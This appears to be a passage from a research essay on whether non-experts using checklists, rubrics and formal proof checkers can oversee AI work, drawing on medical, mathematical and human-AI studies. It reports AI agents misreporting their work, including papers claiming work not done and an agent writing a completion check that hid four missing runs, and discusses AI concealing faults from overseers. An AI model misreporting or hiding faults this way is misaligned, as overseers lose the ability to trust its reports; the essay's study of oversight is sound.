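Deaths here include stillbirths and the deaths of mothers or babies within seven days. Staff performed many more of the steps, but the outcomes were virtually the same. The trial showed no sign of a benefit, though the uncertainty runs from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase, which does not quite exclude the 15% reduction its designers had hoped for.

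Staff may still have done some steps too rarely to matter. Even with coaching, they followed proper hand hygiene in only 35% of births. Other steps help only if they lead to the right action. Staff measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. Semrau and colleagues also mention gaps in technical skill, shortages of supplies, poor management and the women's health before they arrived. They did not measure most of these, so we cannot tell from the trial how much of the failure came from missing expertise.

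A later analysis, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020), complicates the result. It examined 3,274 observed births at clinics with and without the programme. Each additional step that staff performed was associated with 18% lower odds that the baby would be stillborn or die within a week. There is separate evidence that many of these steps save lives, but the association could also arise because clinics that complete more steps have better staff, better management or healthier patients. The observers recorded whether staff took a woman's blood pressure, for example, but not whether they took it correctly or responded properly to the reading.

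Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, found that staff performed more of the steps when coaches came more often, but that mothers and babies did no better. The new habits also faded, and four months after the coaching ended, staff used the checklist when admitting 17% of women, down from 57% during the early months.

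An organisation that measures its overseers by completed checklists could make the same mistake. As completion rose, it might assume that its overseers were catching more faults, even if they did not know what to do with what they found.

### Experts, novices and faults that do not hide

In the clearest successes, people who already knew the work used procedures mostly to avoid missing steps. Symptom-based reactor procedures went further by letting trained operators act without first making a diagnosis they might get wrong. The child-illness protocol went further still, letting workers with shorter training perform about as well as colleagues with more. That success depended on a course with real patients and on signs that people can learn to recognise in days. No case involved someone without relevant training judging specialist work from a written list alone.

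In none of these cases was the thing being checked trying to deceive anyone. A gust lock stays where the pilot left it, and a child with pneumonia still breathes fast when a nurse counts the breaths. The light at Three Mile Island misled the operators, but it would have misled any crew, and engineers could correct the design once they understood it. Aviation and nuclear power could improve their procedures after each accident because the next fault of that kind would probably look much like the last. Overseers cannot rely on that similarity when an AI system conceals its faults.

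## Whether expert judgement can be broken into steps a layperson can apply

In one part of mathematics, people have divided checking into steps so small that none needs judgement. A formal proof states a theorem and every step of the argument in a computer language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The program can be far simpler than the person or AI system that found the proof, and it works equally well for a proof by a student or by an AI more capable than any mathematician. The optimists' idea works almost perfectly here, so checklists for other kinds of work can be compared with this case.

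### Proofs that a small program can check

Many recent AI proofs use Lean, a language in which a proof is written as code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that Lean's checking program is kept small so that people can audit it. Lean can also list every axiom, or basic assumption, that a proof relies on.

*Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) describes one such proof. The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers, such as all the totals someone can make by adding 3s and 5s. Researchers gave an AI system called AxiomProver a description of the problem in ordinary mathematical language, the version of Lean to use, and a one-line instruction to state and prove the conjecture. AxiomProver returned one file with the conjecture written in Lean and another with a complete proof.

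Someone who knows no mathematics could check a proof like this in three steps:

1. Run the checker and confirm that it reports no errors.
2. Confirm that the proof does not contain "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved.
3. Ask for the list of axioms and compare it with the three standard ones.

Each item has a yes-or-no answer, and together the items would expose any gap in the logic unless the checker has a bug. Coverage, item accuracy and follow-through are therefore all close to 1 for logical errors.

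Formal checking is valuable because AI mathematics in ordinary prose is often wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project that graded 200 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct", so an overseer who deferred to the AI system would nearly always have been wrong. Reviews by other AI models are a poor substitute for formal checking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took eight days to translate almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) into Lean. On the second day, the translation revealed gaps in two arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed.

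### What the checker leaves to an expert

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses what its author meant. For example, someone formalizing the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might accidentally add a condition that no number can meet, such as being both above 2 and below 2. The formal statement would then be true only because it applies to no numbers, so proving it would not prove the original claim.

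Such mistakes can be hard to see. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A formula can therefore look exactly like the one in a textbook and mean something else. A mathematician who knows Lean would look out for this, but a layperson comparing the symbols would find nothing wrong.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects, including impossible conditions and missing assumptions, in collections of Lean problems. The risk is greater when an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof, as AxiomProver did.

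AI reviewers do not reliably catch these mistakes either. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three wrong statements that survived several rounds of AI review. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve, although the curve could rise above the rectangle. The AI agent kept failing to prove these statements and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and treat repeated failure as a sign that it may be wrong. A layperson could notice repeated failure, but would probably need help to find a counterexample.

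People can also turn part of this review into a procedure. For each of the 200 formal problems in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), one AI reviewer compared the statement with its source clause by clause, while another looked for loopholes that would make the statement easy to prove or refute. Looking for loopholes can also expose faults that nobody has listed.

The expert also has much less left to check, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code. The author read the paper and its proofs, but checked only the main definitions and statements in the Lean code.

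In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results that one of its models had proved and then formalised in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish between the formal statement, the theorem in the published manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. Lean verifies only the proof of the formal statement. People have to compare that statement with the theorem in the manuscript, and they need to know the field to judge the advertised achievement. For example, reviewers accepted the proofs in one chapter but thought it should distinguish more clearly between a new result and a new method.

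Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments from a review project they had contributed to and found that no reported error in a main result had survived scrutiny. One early report arose because software extracting text from a PDF dropped the bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula. A checklist item telling reviewers to check every objection against the original document would have prevented the false report, and anyone could follow that instruction.

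Most expert work has no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lawyers and doctors have no complete set of rules that a program could use to check that each step of an argument follows from the last, so a person has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In Ought's 2020 film-review experiment, the steps were in ordinary language and each judge saw only one of them. At least four judges estimated how likely each step was to be sound. The analysis covers 49 arguments. Experts who had read the reviews judged the main claim true in 24 of them and false in 25.

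When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. They did better with two-level arguments, which had subclaims between the quotations and the main claim.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

The method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also more than half of the true ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 0.91, and its recall (the share of true claims that it accepted) was 0.42. Its overall accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

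These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought saw the results before choosing how to combine the judges' estimates for each step and how high the combined estimate had to be for the step to pass. With the settings used for the table, a step passed if its most sceptical judge, or nearly the most sceptical, thought it at least 23% likely to be sound. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, precision fell to 0.60, recall to 0.25 and accuracy to 55%. Choosing settings this way can make even guesswork look good. It gave the bare claims a precision of 1.0, because the method accepted only two of them and both happened to be true.

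The sample was also small. With only 11 accepted claims, the true precision could have been about 60% even if Ought had fixed the settings in advance. One-level arguments, in which quotations support the main claim directly, reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36. The experiment could not show whether the second level helped, which matters because the hope is that people can judge harder arguments by dividing them further.

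To study the failures, Ought used intermediate settings that let nine false claims through. One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
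- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims sound relevant, and the last comes close to the main claim, but none explains why the reviewer was excited. The reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. A judge who accepted all four still had to notice that nothing connected the excitement to the political statement.

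The second expert could object only by quoting the review, so they had no way to point out that a connection was missing from someone else's argument.

Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed. A judge can question a misleading quotation because it is on the page, but to notice missing evidence, a judge has to work out what evidence the claim would need, which is much of what an expert knows. The health rubric that Zhang and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, catching false data more often than missing data.

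Splitting the argument also removed context. Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Details elsewhere in the review, such as one character having graduated from college, showed that they were older, but these were scattered and the objecting expert could not easily fit them into a short quotation.

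Ought suggested letting objectors write their own claims and dividing complex steps further, but had not tried either. Letting objectors write claims would probably have helped with the banned film, because the objector could have written that the subclaims leave out what the reviewer was excited about. Dividing steps better would still depend on the experts who build the arguments. Their mistakes contributed to 8 of the 12 cases in which the method rejected a true claim under the same settings.

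### Passing a problem from one person to the next

In 2018 Ought tried dividing the work itself among 103 volunteer programmers, who worked on mathematical programming problems in a relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. One person working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work altogether, and solved four.

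The result is less damning than it sounds, because forty-eight hours allowed only about seven turns per problem and most players were new to the format. Ought also did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, so we cannot tell how much the relay slowed the players down.

The longest relay passed through 41 players and still ended with a single faulty line of code, which set one digit wrongly. Players could check automatically whether a final answer was wrong, but the check did not locate the mistake, and ten minutes was too short to find it in a large program. Similarly, an overseer with a reliable test of an AI system's results may be able to reject bad work but not to say what is wrong with it.

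One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the entire turn reading them. Turns went better when somebody had left a clear task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the whole problem. But somebody had to understand the problem well enough to separate out such a task. An expert writing a checklist can do this in advance, with as much time as necessary, whereas the relay players had to do it during their ten-minute turns. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to divide a problem than about whether laypeople can follow steps that an expert has prepared.

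### How much of an expert's judgement fits on a list

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) measured how much of scientists' judgement a rubric could capture. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and said what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. AI agents then tried to carry out the research and write the papers.

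Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' requirements into instructions for the agents and rubrics for grading them. The scientists then corrected these documents line by line, making 112 edits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra applied the finished rubrics.

Some of the edits corrected mistakes in the AI drafts. One draft item was whether the proposed method kept a particular software setting. The scientist replaced this with the physical meaning of the setting, that an isolated atom has zero energy. Another item required a method's motivation to come from one narrow area of research, and the scientist widened it to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. A layperson could have applied either version of these items without realising that the AI's version was worse.

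To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues gave each original paper's author three AI-written follow-ups without saying which model wrote which. The scientists said whether each follow-up met its goal, what major weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, and how its quality and impact compared with their own paper's. Lee and colleagues split these answers into separate criticisms, then checked whether any rubric item addressed each one and, if so, whether GPT-6 Astra's verdict matched the scientist's.

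| | Meeting the goal | Major weaknesses | Quality and impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms | 41 | 133 | 73 |
| Covered by the rubric, average per paper | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| Same verdict where covered, average per paper | 100% | 80% | 69% |
| Covered, all criticisms together | 100% | 94% | 75% |
| Same verdict where covered, all criticisms together | 100% | 83% | 64% |

The rubrics' coverage of the major weaknesses is impressive because the scientists finished writing them before they saw any of the AI-written papers. Quality and impact were harder to capture. The lower figure of 75% counts every criticism equally, which gives more weight to the papers that scientists criticised most. It is lower because the rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms of those papers. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 52% to 100%.

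Multiplying coverage by agreement gives the share of the scientists' criticisms that the whole process reproduced. That share is about 78% for major weaknesses (0.94 × 0.83) and about 48% for quality and impact (0.75 × 0.64). Both figures may be too high, because the scientists who supplied the criticisms had also helped to write the rubrics. Other experts might have raised points that the rubrics did not cover.

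A grader can miss a fault even when the rubric covers it. A scientist complained that an AI-written paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, and GPT-6 Astra passed the paper on both because the paper compared the new method with several earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the comparisons were there, but saw no explanation of why the method took the form it did. Ought's judges missed the same kind of fault when they overlooked the missing link between the reviewer's excitement and the film's politics. Another scientist complained that the papers did not tell a story, and it is hard to imagine a yes-or-no item that would capture this.

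The rubrics were probably most useful for checking integrity, meaning whether a paper honestly described the work behind it. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. A paper could have more than one problem. One failed item was enough to fail the integrity check, but 104 papers would still have failed if they had needed to pass only 90% of the items.

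It seems a layperson could find some of these faults. In one project, an agent using Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings. It scheduled them at only one, then wrote a completion check based on that schedule. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. Anyone who compared the original plan with the list of completed runs could have noticed the missing runs without understanding the mathematics.

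Lee and colleagues did not test this with laypeople, though. They also did not ask the scientists in their comparison to check papers against code and logs, so the figure of 114 depends on GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine models tested and had the best integrity record, passing on 11 of its 15 papers.

In some fields, a checklist item is of little use unless it includes the right answer. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents use general guidance from experts to write rubrics for financial research. On three sets of questions, the AI-written rubrics matched both the requirement and the expected value for 61%, 41% and 81% of the items in experts' own rubrics. Simpler AI methods often named the right requirement but left out the value or got it wrong.

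A company's debt ratio would matter a great deal to a layperson, as the answer card does in Lavinda's chemistry packets. But unlike the yield of a known reaction, the ratio changes over time, so somebody has to recalculate it whenever the company publishes new accounts.

Experts' rubrics are also imperfect. *FinAutoRubric* reports confirmed errors in some of them, and three analysts who compared rubrics without knowing their source preferred the AI-written ones overall. The analysts worked for the company behind the system, so others might judge differently. The three analysts also disagreed about how far a rubric should break an answer into steps, which suggests there may be no single correct list for an expert to write.

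### The same criteria in different hands

An expert may know what an item means without having put all of it into words. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with 27 people who were experts through experience. Ten were blind or partially sighted and lived in the UK, and the others came from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants discussed AI-generated images of six objects, including a guide cane, a drum and a racing boat, and said what made each image a good or bad depiction.

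The researchers turned these discussions into short lists of yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet all of them to pass. A guide cane, for example, had to be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and could not have a curved handle or look like a wooden walking stick.

To make the rubrics easier to apply, the researchers left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a cane could have red reflective tape. This also hid disagreement among the experts, who had differed on a third of the images they discussed. When a researcher applied the rubrics to the same images, the results matched the majority view more than 80% of the time. That is encouraging, although the rubrics came from discussions of those images.

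For a test on 300 new images, the researcher who had led the workshops for an object also applied its rubric, to keep the ratings consistent. That researcher had heard participants explain what they meant by each criterion, and a rater who had not may read the criteria differently. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that worked from the written criteria, agreed with the researchers on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object.

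GPT-4o and the researcher disagreed more often on some single criteria than on whole images. They agreed 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% of the time on the shape of a racing boat's stern and 39% on whether braille cells had a valid arrangement. The researchers found that none of the 50 boat images met every criterion, while GPT-4o passed 17% of them.

Unclear wording may not explain all of these differences, because GPT-4o was probably poor at seeing shapes. A person might have done better. Still, a rater has to know what a valid braille cell looks like to judge whether a picture contains one, but needs no special knowledge to recognise white. A checklist for laypeople could include a photograph or diagram for items like the braille cell, much as police witnesses can pick a nose from a set of pictures without having to describe it.

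People without the relevant experience may also choose the wrong criteria. Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics for comparison. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, a device that blind people use to write and read notes by touch, required a display for visual feedback. That requirement sounds sensible to a sighted reader, who might apply it carefully and so reject accurate pictures.

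### When the right answer is not on the list

Doctors have used another kind of checklist, which lists the possible causes of a symptom so that they do not settle on one too early. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues tested what happens when such a list is incomplete (*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, 2021). Ninety medical students in Berlin, in their fourth of six years, each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. They watched a video of each patient and could order up to 30 tests, such as X-rays and recordings of heart sounds.

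One group of students received no help. Another had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them at the end. A third had the same instructions and also received a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for half of their patients, and the researchers warned them that it might be missing.

| Help | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence, from 10 to 100 | Average time |
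|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write down and rank possibilities | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

A list that included the right diagnosis helped students a great deal. The general instruction to consider alternatives made no clear difference, which suggests that the knowledge on the list helped more than the procedure did. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, students did slightly worse than those with no list (43% against 49%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. In about two-thirds of these cases, they had written down the right diagnosis but often chose another one.

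These results allow a rough estimate of how complete a list has to be. If it contains the right diagnosis in a share c of cases, expected accuracy is 0.75 × c + 0.43 × (1 − c). This exceeds the 49% that students reached without a list when c is above about 0.19, so a list that covers one case in five would do no harm on average. If the true accuracy with an incomplete list is 32%, the bottom of its margin of error, the list would have to cover about 40% of cases. An overseer's checklist can therefore be useful even when it is far from complete, at least if unlisted faults are no more serious than listed ones.

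The students already had several years of medical training, and needed it to interpret the test results. A layperson given the same 17 diagnoses would have had little basis for choosing among them. Other studies of diagnostic checklists also tested trained people, with mixed results. *Diagnostic Errors* found no significant difference between postgraduate trainees who used checklists and those who did not. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites earlier experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors when they reviewed their diagnoses with a checklist. The relative benefit held at every level of expertise. This is some evidence against the sceptics, who should expect less-trained users to gain less, but even the least experienced participants were clinicians.

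The effect on confidence is more worrying for oversight. After adjusting for case difficulty and whether the answers were right, Kämmer and colleagues found that a checklist raised students' confidence by about 10 points whether or not it contained the right diagnosis. An organisation that refers work to a specialist only when an overseer feels unsure could therefore fail to refer the cases its checklist does not cover.

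## What non-experts with procedures catch in AI work

The medical students in Berlin had to find a diagnosis themselves, whereas an overseer usually has to decide whether to accept an AI system's answer. Researchers have put non-experts in this position using questions with known answers, which makes it possible to compare people's accuracy with the deference baseline.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

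Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching in 2022 with two sets of four-option questions, one from exams in specialist subjects and one about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each story question, too little to read the whole story. Before answering questions in either set, they could chat with an Anthropic model in any way they liked, with no checklist to follow.

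| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People who chatted with the model beat the deference baseline by about 18 percentage points, or about 10 if the baseline is the model at its best. But on the exam questions where their combined vote was most confident, at 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

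The experiment reported results from only four people on each set. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each because that person did far better alone than the others and beat the model. Sandwiching requires such exclusions, but dropping the strongest participants makes it harder to see when the model's help is useless. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers do not. This probably taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves.

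The participants worked out an informal procedure as they went. They asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and they asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question. They cleared the conversation between questions so that an earlier mistake would not affect later answers. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

*Confirmation bias* offers an explanation for the gains other than this procedure. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If long questioning exposed the model's errors, one might expect participants to have sent more messages when they ended up right. They may instead have answered the questions they already knew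 and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

The message counts alone can't settle this, because people probably send more messages about harder questions. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose that people working alone either know the answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2%, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they answer those themselves and defer to the model on the rest, their expected score is

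0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants scored 75.4%. The strategy would do somewhat worse in practice, because people and models tend to know the same easy facts. Even so, the participants may have added knowledge that the model lacked, but little skill at judging its answers. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would add at most about two points.

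This explanation does not fit the story questions, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. On those questions, participants could check the model's claims against the story itself.

### Questioning strategies in unfamiliar subjects

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that participants were unlikely to know more about than the model. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so a participant who always deferred to it would score 75%.

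Participants first answered on their own and then questioned GPT-3.5, without using the web. They all received the strategies earlier participants had worked out, such as asking for specific facts and clearing the conversation to cross-examine the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% but remained below the baseline, and the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Each participant had one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. Judging by the overall score, they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. When three in four answers are right, overseers beat the baseline only if they catch wrong answers more than three times as often as they reject right ones, but these participants did so only about twice as often.

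Participants made 40 of their 72 catches through skilful questioning, by drawing out contradictions, piecing the answer together from several replies, or both. Those 40 were about 21% of all the wrong answers. In 20 of the other conversations, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In the remaining 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. A model that was consistently wrong, or good at hiding its errors, would give participants few contradictions to find.

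Everyone received the strategies, so the study cannot show whether the strategies helped. It shows only that people who had them did worse than they would have by accepting every answer.

Half of the participants also read GPT-3.5's arguments for both options before they began their questions. They scored 73% and the others 69%, which is not clear evidence that the arguments improved accuracy overall. But on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, participants who had read both arguments did significantly better. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result fits the evidence that people judge better after a debate than after hearing one side. Offering some participants a £6 bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

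### A list of things to verify

The second study comes closer to a test of a checklist. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, and each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, a participant followed these steps:

1. Estimate how likely each option was to be right.
2. Read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, knowing that such answers were right most of the time but not always.
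3. Read a list of six things to verify, each with a priority (only half of the participants received this list).
4. Revise the estimate.
5. Search the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
6. Give a final estimate.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so always deferring to it would again have scored 75%. GPT-4 itself, rather than an expert, wrote the list when asked for six questions that would help someone judge its answer.

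One item asked for the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed by a single word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. GPT-4 explained that *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* means to scream, and chose the first. Its list, in outline, was:

1. What exactly does *klaku* mean? (high priority)
2. What exactly does *krixa* mean? (high priority)
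3. Does the opening really mean "At the funeral, I"? (medium priority)
4. Does the rest correctly express "can only"? (medium priority)
5. Is there a more accurate way to say this in Lojban? (low priority)
6. Could any nuance or idiom affect the translation? (low priority)

Anyone can look up two words in an online dictionary. But one dictionary defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling, so the reader still has to notice that "cry" can mean either weep or shout. The third and fourth questions don't help the reader choose, because both translations use the same words there. The last two would be hard to answer without knowing Lojban well. Recchia and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4 was right about this sentence, but the list shows how sensible checks can lead a layperson to examine parts of the work that don't help decide between the translations.

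Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Given the spread of scores, the list's true effect was probably between a loss of about three points and a gain of about one, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for this list and these questions. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the list scored significantly lower, at 72% against 74%. The difference disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who received $15 for each right answer and had more freedom over how long to search.

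People who had the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people without it when the answer was right, but just as far when it was wrong. So the list didn't help them catch GPT-4's mistakes.

### Why the list did not help

Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The experts, who did not see the priorities, marked each item that seemed likely to lead a non-expert's research in a helpful direction.

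| Subject | Helpful items | Helpful items among those marked high priority |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 6 of 18 | 5 of 10 |
| Evidence law | 8 of 18 | 5 of 8 |
| Lojban | 4 of 18 | 3 of 12 |
| Surgery | 10 of 18 | 9 of 13 |
| All | 28 of 72 | 22 of 43 |

Most items were unhelpful, but each of the 12 lists had at least one helpful item. The failure must therefore have come later, when participants chose which items to pursue, researched them and decided what the results meant.

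GPT-4's priority ratings were somewhat informative, since experts approved of about half of the high-priority items but only about a fifth of the rest. But GPT-4 had marked 43 of the 72 items as high priority, so participants still had to choose among several. They had 20 minutes for six items, or little more than three minutes each. An expert could have seen at once which item mattered, but a participant who could not might have spent most of the time on the others.

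Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the list may have divided people's attention, or that the subjects were too specialised to learn in 20 minutes. They did not measure how closely participants followed the list, so the study can't distinguish poor item accuracy from participants' failure to follow it.

Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A related tendency, automation bias, is to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can seem to support the conclusion. In the Lojban example, someone who confirmed that the opening meant "At the funeral, I" might have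 trusted GPT-4 more, even though both translations opened that way.

A small comparison group suggests that seeing the answer first did some harm. Ten people researched the same questions without AI help and averaged 73%, the same as those with the list, but their scores varied much more. Two got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others got 24 and 28. These ten people were not randomly assigned, so the two best may just have been unusually good researchers. Still, they show that a non-expert with a web browser could beat the baseline by more than 10 points.

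Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people working with an AI system did worse if they saw its answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves. A useful procedure that takes no expertise might therefore be to research the question before reading the AI system's answer. A quick guess beforehand is apparently not enough, since everyone in the second study had made one.

The best researchers' methods may be harder to pass on. Recchia and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4o on 72 records of searches by the two top scorers, but the model did no better than when they simply asked it for the answer.

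These disappointing results fit a wider pattern. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI system and to hurt when they were worse. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a procedure helped human judges do better than they would by simply reading a leading model's answer and argument.

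Optimists can fairly reply that the second study tested a poor list. GPT-4 is far behind current models and was looking for faults in its own answers, so it may have overlooked the same problems it missed when writing them. A current model would probably write a better list, but its remaining errors would also be harder to find.

### Source passages and AI explanations

Non-experts did much better when they had the evidence in front of them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, on points such as where the study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some answers with plausible false ones, so that on average 30% were wrong and the deference baseline was about 70%.

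One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked most relevant to the answer. A third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. The table applies each group's accuracy and acceptance rate to 100 answers.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 30 | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 70 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
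| Right decisions, out of 100 | 86 | 83 | 81 |
| Average time for a right decision | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

All three groups beat the baseline, and the differences in their overall accuracy could be due to chance. But the groups differed greatly in the kinds of mistakes they made. People with the AI explanation missed 18 of the 30 wrong answers, while those with the paragraphs missed 6. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy might choose the explanations because they were fastest. If a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm, the paragraphs are better.

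People who saw the explanations also trusted the model more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 among those with the full article. The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a place name, but people with the full article were more accurate on lists and summaries than those with the explanation. A paragraph or an explanation can leave out part of what someone needs to check a summary.

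The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer, which may have made the justifications sound like independent approval. Participants might have missed fewer errors if the explanations had given the case for and against each answer.

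The test conditions also favored the participants in other ways. Irons and colleagues replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the supporting material, so follow-through was higher than it would be at work. The articles were also written for the general public, and noticing that a study done in Scotland had been placed in Alberta takes no training. Kotchka would have been in a similar position if he had only had to check whether his brief quoted a judgment accurately.

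The model's original answers also contained no errors for these readers to catch, according to one of the researchers, who had checked them all. Someone who accepted those answers unread would have scored 100%. A reader with the full article who rejected correct answers at the same rate as in the experiment would have scored about 91%.

### How people check when nobody gives them a procedure

Outside experiments, most people have to invent their own checks. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave usable answers to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 13% said they always did.

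About a quarter said they compared the output with other sources, often through a search engine. Some followed the AI system's links, asked a second system or consulted a person who knew the subject. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. That habit works for the milder capability gap. In specialist work, it misses the faults an overseer most needs help with, because a layperson will not find them suspicious.

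These habits are self-reported. Kelley and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught an error, so we can't compare the habits with a baseline of simply deferring to the AI. The survey does show that respondents preferred reminders to verify results over statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to do so. One wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check."

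### Checklists that experts write

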